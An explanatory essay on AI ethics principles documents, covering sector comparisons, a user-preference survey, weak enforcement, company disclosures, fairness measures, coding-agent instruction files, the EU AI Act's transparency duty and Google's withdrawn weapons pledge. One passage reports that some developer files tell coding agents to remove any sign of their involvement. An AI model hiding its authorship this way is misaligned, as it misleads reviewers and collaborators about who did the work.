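The documents differ more clearly by type of organisation than by region. Schiff and colleagues compared the public sector (governments and intergovernmental bodies), companies, and non-governmental organisations, which they defined to include universities and professional associations.

| Sector | Documents | Topics covered, of 25 | Average score (0 to 2) | Average length in pages |
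|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54 | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 |
| Non-governmental | 32 | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 |
| Companies | 26 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 14 |

On average, companies cover about 3.5 fewer topics than non-governmental organisations and about 4.6 fewer than the public sector. They give relatively high priority to social responsibility, trust, transparency, and bias and fairness. Schiff and colleagues point out that a company can claim to fix several of these problems with better engineering. Governments write much more about unemployment and economic growth. Non-governmental organisations pay more attention than companies to accountability, hostile uses of AI, misinformation and explainability.

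Companies discuss fewer topics than the other sectors, but in about as much depth. Their average score is low because topics they leave out score zero, and their documents are about a third as long as the others. When Schiff and colleagues excluded the missing topics, all three sectors averaged between about 1.5 and 1.63.

The sectors also differ in whom they consult. About three-quarters of the public documents were produced by several organisations or a wider group of people, and half had broad participation, for example through workshops or public comment. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small committee. The researchers relied on each document's account of its origins, so they may have missed some consultations. More than half of the public documents discuss in detail how a particular law applies to AI, while only one in five company documents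 goes beyond a brief mention of a law.

Issuers can differ in these ways and still agree on the five leading topics. But a pooled percentage depends on which kinds of issuers are in the sample, and a larger share of companies would make unemployment look like a less common concern.

### What users choose

None of these counts measures whether the people who use AI care about the same principles. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with the 11 principles from the Zurich review. They recruited 829 people through online panels: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined using AI in one of three settings (medical treatment, a bank loan application or education), then chose between two imaginary systems 11 times. Each system came with four of the principles, picked at random and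 explained in short phrases.

The researchers estimated a weight for each principle from these choices. In their model, the value V of a system is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the probability that someone prefers system A to system B is e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)). Solidarity's weight is set to zero. The table compares the weights with the order of the principles in the Zurich documents and includes the two countries that differed most from the overall result.

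| Principle | Rank in the 84 documents | All users | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Justice and fairness | 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Transparency | 1 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Trust | 8 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Non-maleficence | joint 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Responsibility | joint 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Dignity | 10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Beneficence | 6 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
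| Freedom and autonomy | 7 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sustainability | 9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Solidarity | 11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The two orders are broadly similar. The documents' top five principles are all among the users' top six, and sustainability and solidarity come near the bottom of both lists. But users put privacy first and cared more about trust than its place in the documents suggests. The preferences are also fairly weak. By the study's formula, people would choose a system with privacy over an otherwise identical one with solidarity only about 56% of the time.

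Chinese participants gave privacy and non-maleficence much less weight than the others did. Part of this difference could be noise, since people who choose less consistently produce smaller weights for every principle, and the Chinese participants came from a different panel. The ranking within China is more reliable, and it put fairness and transparency first and privacy fifth. Priorities also varied by setting, with non-maleficence gaining weight in medicine and fairness becoming the top principle for bank loans. This supports the point that a list of principles does not determine their order of priority.

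Carroll and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. The largest group, with 47%, had no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Another 32% gave moderate weight to nearly all the principles, 13% cared mainly about privacy and 8% mainly about avoiding harm. The researchers call the largest group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may be content to leave ethics to regulators. That is possible, but people who found the task confusing or clicked through it quickly would produce much the same pattern, and the attention check came before the choices began.

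The study has two important limits as a test of whether the documents represent views around the world. It covers no country in Africa or South America, so it does not fill the largest gaps in the document samples. All 11 principles also came from the documents, so participants could not choose a principle that the issuers had overlooked.

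## What the documents reveal about conduct

An AI principles document shows what an organisation was willing to say in public. The easiest way to check whether the organisation backs up its statements is to look in the document for an enforcement mechanism, a means of detecting breaches and attaching consequences to them. In April 2020, Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory (about 6%). Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, and state bodies mostly made recommendations to public administrators. Even the IEEE's guidelines had little effect at Facebook, Google and Twitter, which did not implement them although many of their engineers were IEEE members.

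The figure is low partly because the inventory leaves out laws, which courts and regulators enforce. A company may also enforce its principles through an internal policy that it doesn't publish. Even so, a reader of a typical document will not learn who checks compliance or what happens after a breach.

In 2019, AlgorithmWatch knew of only three or four documents with any sign of oversight or enforcement. It argued that if an organisation commits to guidelines but sets up no way of governing them, outsiders may assume that they are "mere window-dressing", and the organisation has to prove otherwise. It also conceded that such a commitment is "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the organisation to it. A year later, Haas and Gießler asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce do more harm than having none. They gave no example of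 such harm, but a government might put off legislation because companies had promised to regulate themselves.

### What 200 technology companies disclose

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies' social and environmental performance, looks for evidence beyond the principles. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark covers 200 of the world's most influential technology companies. The figures below come from the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, which covers disclosures up to 2025.

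| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own AI principles | 77 | 38.5% |
| AI principles that include respect for human rights | 41 | 20.5% |
| How it governs AI internally | 24 | 12% |
| A comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI | 0 | 0% |

A human rights impact assessment is a study of whom a product could harm, how, and what the company should do about it. The World Benchmarking Alliance set a demanding standard, requiring proof that a company had assessed the AI systems it develops, buys or uses, including the assessment's scope, the groups affected and the results. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. In July 2026, the Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* repeated that none of the 200 companies had provided such evidence.

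Companies that do not disclose these assessments may still conduct them. Some told the World Benchmarking Alliance that they do but published few details, and a company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep the results private. In an earlier data release, the Alliance named the lack of clear guidelines for assessing AI in this way as a major obstacle. The zero does mean that outsiders cannot check any of the 200 companies against this standard.

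Whether a company has published principles is also a poor guide to its conduct. Nintendo has no standalone AI policy, yet it publicly avoids using generative AI tools to design its games. The benchmark's rules, which the data platform Wikirate publishes, also exclude some companies that have made a public statement. The principles must be the company's own, so endorsing the OECD's does not count. A passage in an annual report does not count either.

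The number of companies with principles is still growing, but more slowly. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 14 of the 100 companies it assessed in 2020 had them. By September 2023 the figure was 52 of 200, and a year later it was 71. Nineteen companies published principles for the first time in 2024, but only nine in 2025. As a share of the companies that still had no principles, that was a fall from about 13% to about 7%, so the slowdown is not just because fewer companies were left to publish them.

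These yearly figures are not fully comparable. Adding nine newcomers to 71 gives 80, not 77, so at least three companies must have dropped out of the count. The Alliance found AI governance structures, such as ethics committees, at 41 companies in 2024, while only 24 explained their governance in 2025. The Alliance has tightened its criteria, which probably explains most of the difference, since 17 companies are unlikely to have abolished their committees within a year.

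The Alliance's data also bear on AlgorithmWatch's point that outsiders can use public commitments to press companies. In 2022 the Alliance brought together investors who asked 44 technology companies to publish AI principles, and 19 companies did so within a year and a half. Some privately confirmed that the investors had prompted or hastened their decision. This is decent evidence that pressure can get companies to publish principles, although ChatGPT came out in the same period and gave every technology company another reason to do so. The Alliance acknowledges that principles are widely seen as a "safe" disclosure, and it has since turned to asking how companies implement them.

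The German software company SAP is cited as an example of good practice. Its policy covers all the AI systems it develops or deploys, makes the executive board accountable and requires an ethics assessment of every AI project. SAP has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years and turns down projects that fail the review. This account is much more informative than a list of principles, but without the number of rejected projects it is hard to tell how strict the reviews are.

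### Which principles researchers have learned to measure

Developers who want to honour a principle need a way to tell whether a system meets it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers have proposed for this. They searched two large databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, then added others from citations and expert recommendations. The resulting 257 papers contained 791 measures, which they sorted by the 11 principles from the Zurich review. A typical measure is demographic parity, which compares how often a system makes a positive decision, such as approving a loan, for different groups of people.

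| Principle | Coverage in the 84 Zurich documents | Measures (of 791) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 367 (46%) |
| Transparency | 87% | 167 (21%) |
| Privacy | 56% | 112 (14%) |
| Trust | 33% | 84 (11%) |
| The other seven together | 7% to 71% | 79 (10%) |

About 90% of the measures fall under four principles, though a few measures count under more than one. The remaining 79 are spread across seven principles, including non-maleficence and responsibility, which each appear in 71% of the Zurich documents. This is probably partly because anyone with a dataset can compare approval rates, while responsibility depends on what a company does after something goes wrong, which you can't learn by testing the model.

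The shortage of measures for non-maleficence may be smaller than it looks. Rismani and colleagues included only papers that proposed a way to assess one of the 11 principles, and they acknowledge that researchers don't always present their measures in those terms. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help build a weapon is measuring harm, but may never mention an ethical principle. The database search also ended in August 2023, before researchers developed many of the tests they now use on large language models.

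Even for fairness, the measures cover only part of what the documents promise. Nearly 88% of the measures assess the model or its output, not the wider setting in which people use it. A hospital could use a model that passes every such test and still treat patients unfairly, for example if its staff override the model more often for some groups than for others. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on what score should lead a developer to change a system or withdraw it. Their review covers measures proposed in journals, so it shows what researchers have worked on but not what companies test.

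### What developers tell coding agents

Instructions that developers write for their own tools are closer to everyday practice. Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software, often with little supervision, and developers guide them with text files stored alongside the code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects on the software-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models to look for statements matching any of the eight principles the Australian government published in 2019, and counted a file if either model found one. Using files they labelled by hand, the researchers estimated that this method found 89% of the relevant files and that 85% of the files it flagged were relevant.

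Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files. Accountability appeared in 20.6%, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%. Fairness, which had by far the most measures in the 2025 review, appeared in only 5.6%.

The researchers then read a sample of 679 files to see what the statements required. Of the files on accountability, 60% required the agent to get a person's approval before acting, while only 16% required a person to review the finished work. Transparency mostly meant explaining changes and admitting failures to other developers. Fifteen files dealt with crediting the AI for its contributions, and six of those required the agent to remove any sign of its involvement.

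Fairness mostly meant accessibility and localisation, such as making a program work with a screen reader or translating its menus. None of the 93 fairness files sampled dealt with discrimination or bias, although the Australian definition includes unfair discrimination. A few such files may exist outside the sample, but they are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of all fairness files. Much of this software probably makes no decisions about people, so its developers may have had little reason to mention discrimination. Still, recording only the word "fairness" would have given a misleading impression of what these developers were asking for.

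The 39.4% does not measure how far principles documents have influenced developers, because Gao and colleagues matched statements by content. An instruction to keep passwords out of shared code counts towards privacy and security even if its writer had never heard of AI ethics, and programmers followed that rule long before anyone published AI principles.

The ethics-related instructions in these files are also hard to enforce because nearly all are ordinary prose, which an agent may fail to follow. Developers can instead use permission settings or hooks (small scripts that run automatically and can block an action), but these and other structured files make up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey either kind of instruction.

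### How transparency became a legal duty

Some principles have since gained the enforcement that AlgorithmWatch found missing. One is transparency, the most common principle in the Zurich review, which for some issuers meant only telling people that AI is in use. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI included transparency among seven requirements in its ethics guidelines, which had no legal force. The EU's AI Act later made it a specific duty.

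The EU Artificial Intelligence Act refers to those guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which legislators explain their reasons. Recital 7, in the text published by the Council of the EU, says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements, describes them as non-binding principles and says that it is important to recall them alongside the binding rules.

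Article 50, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 50 Transparency Obligations for Providers and Deployers of Certain AI Systems*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. According to the European Commission, it covers chatbots, AI agents and avatars, and extends to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

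The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the Article 50 rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company that hides the fact that its chatbot is an AI therefore risks a fine as well as criticism from its employees or a non-profit.

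The recitals show that legislators drew on the guidelines, though the EU might have required this kind of disclosure without them. The duty to disclose is much narrower than the principle of transparency. A customer may know that a chatbot has refused a refund and still not know why. To write an enforceable rule, legislators had to choose among the many things issuers meant by transparency, and here they chose one of the least demanding.

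Other parts of the Act will take effect later. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to another firm, Ropes & Gray, legislators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. They left the Article 50 duties largely unchanged.

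### Google's withdrawn pledges

Companies can also withdraw voluntary principles. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) confirmed the change in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. The section had contained all four exclusions Google announced in 2018. Google had warned in an earlier version of its *AI Principles* that "this list may evolve".

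James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave Google's reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published frameworks. They also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

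These are general reasons for revising the principles. The post never mentions the pledges on weapons and surveillance, as an AFP report in Fortune (2025) pointed out, so Google did not directly explain why it dropped them. The revised principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks.

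A coverage count could easily miss this change. Neither the 11 Zurich principles nor the eight Harvard themes include a heading for uses an issuer rules out, and a coder would still find human rights in the new text. Only someone who compares two versions of the same document would see the removal, and the main reviews were not designed to make that comparison.

Google's later dealings with the US military show how much the pledges might have mattered. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company in April 2026 to refuse a deal to supply its Gemini models for classified work. Google went ahead with the deal, which Fortune (2026) reports allows the military to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune contrasts this with 2018,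 when Google gave up Project Maven after employees protested.

The old principles might not have prevented the deal. In 2018, Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Its pledge covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, which is not the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini. But "any lawful purpose" could include choosing targets, and employees who objected to that could have quoted the pledge before Google removed it.

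Google still showed some restraint a year after it removed its published pledge against weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones.
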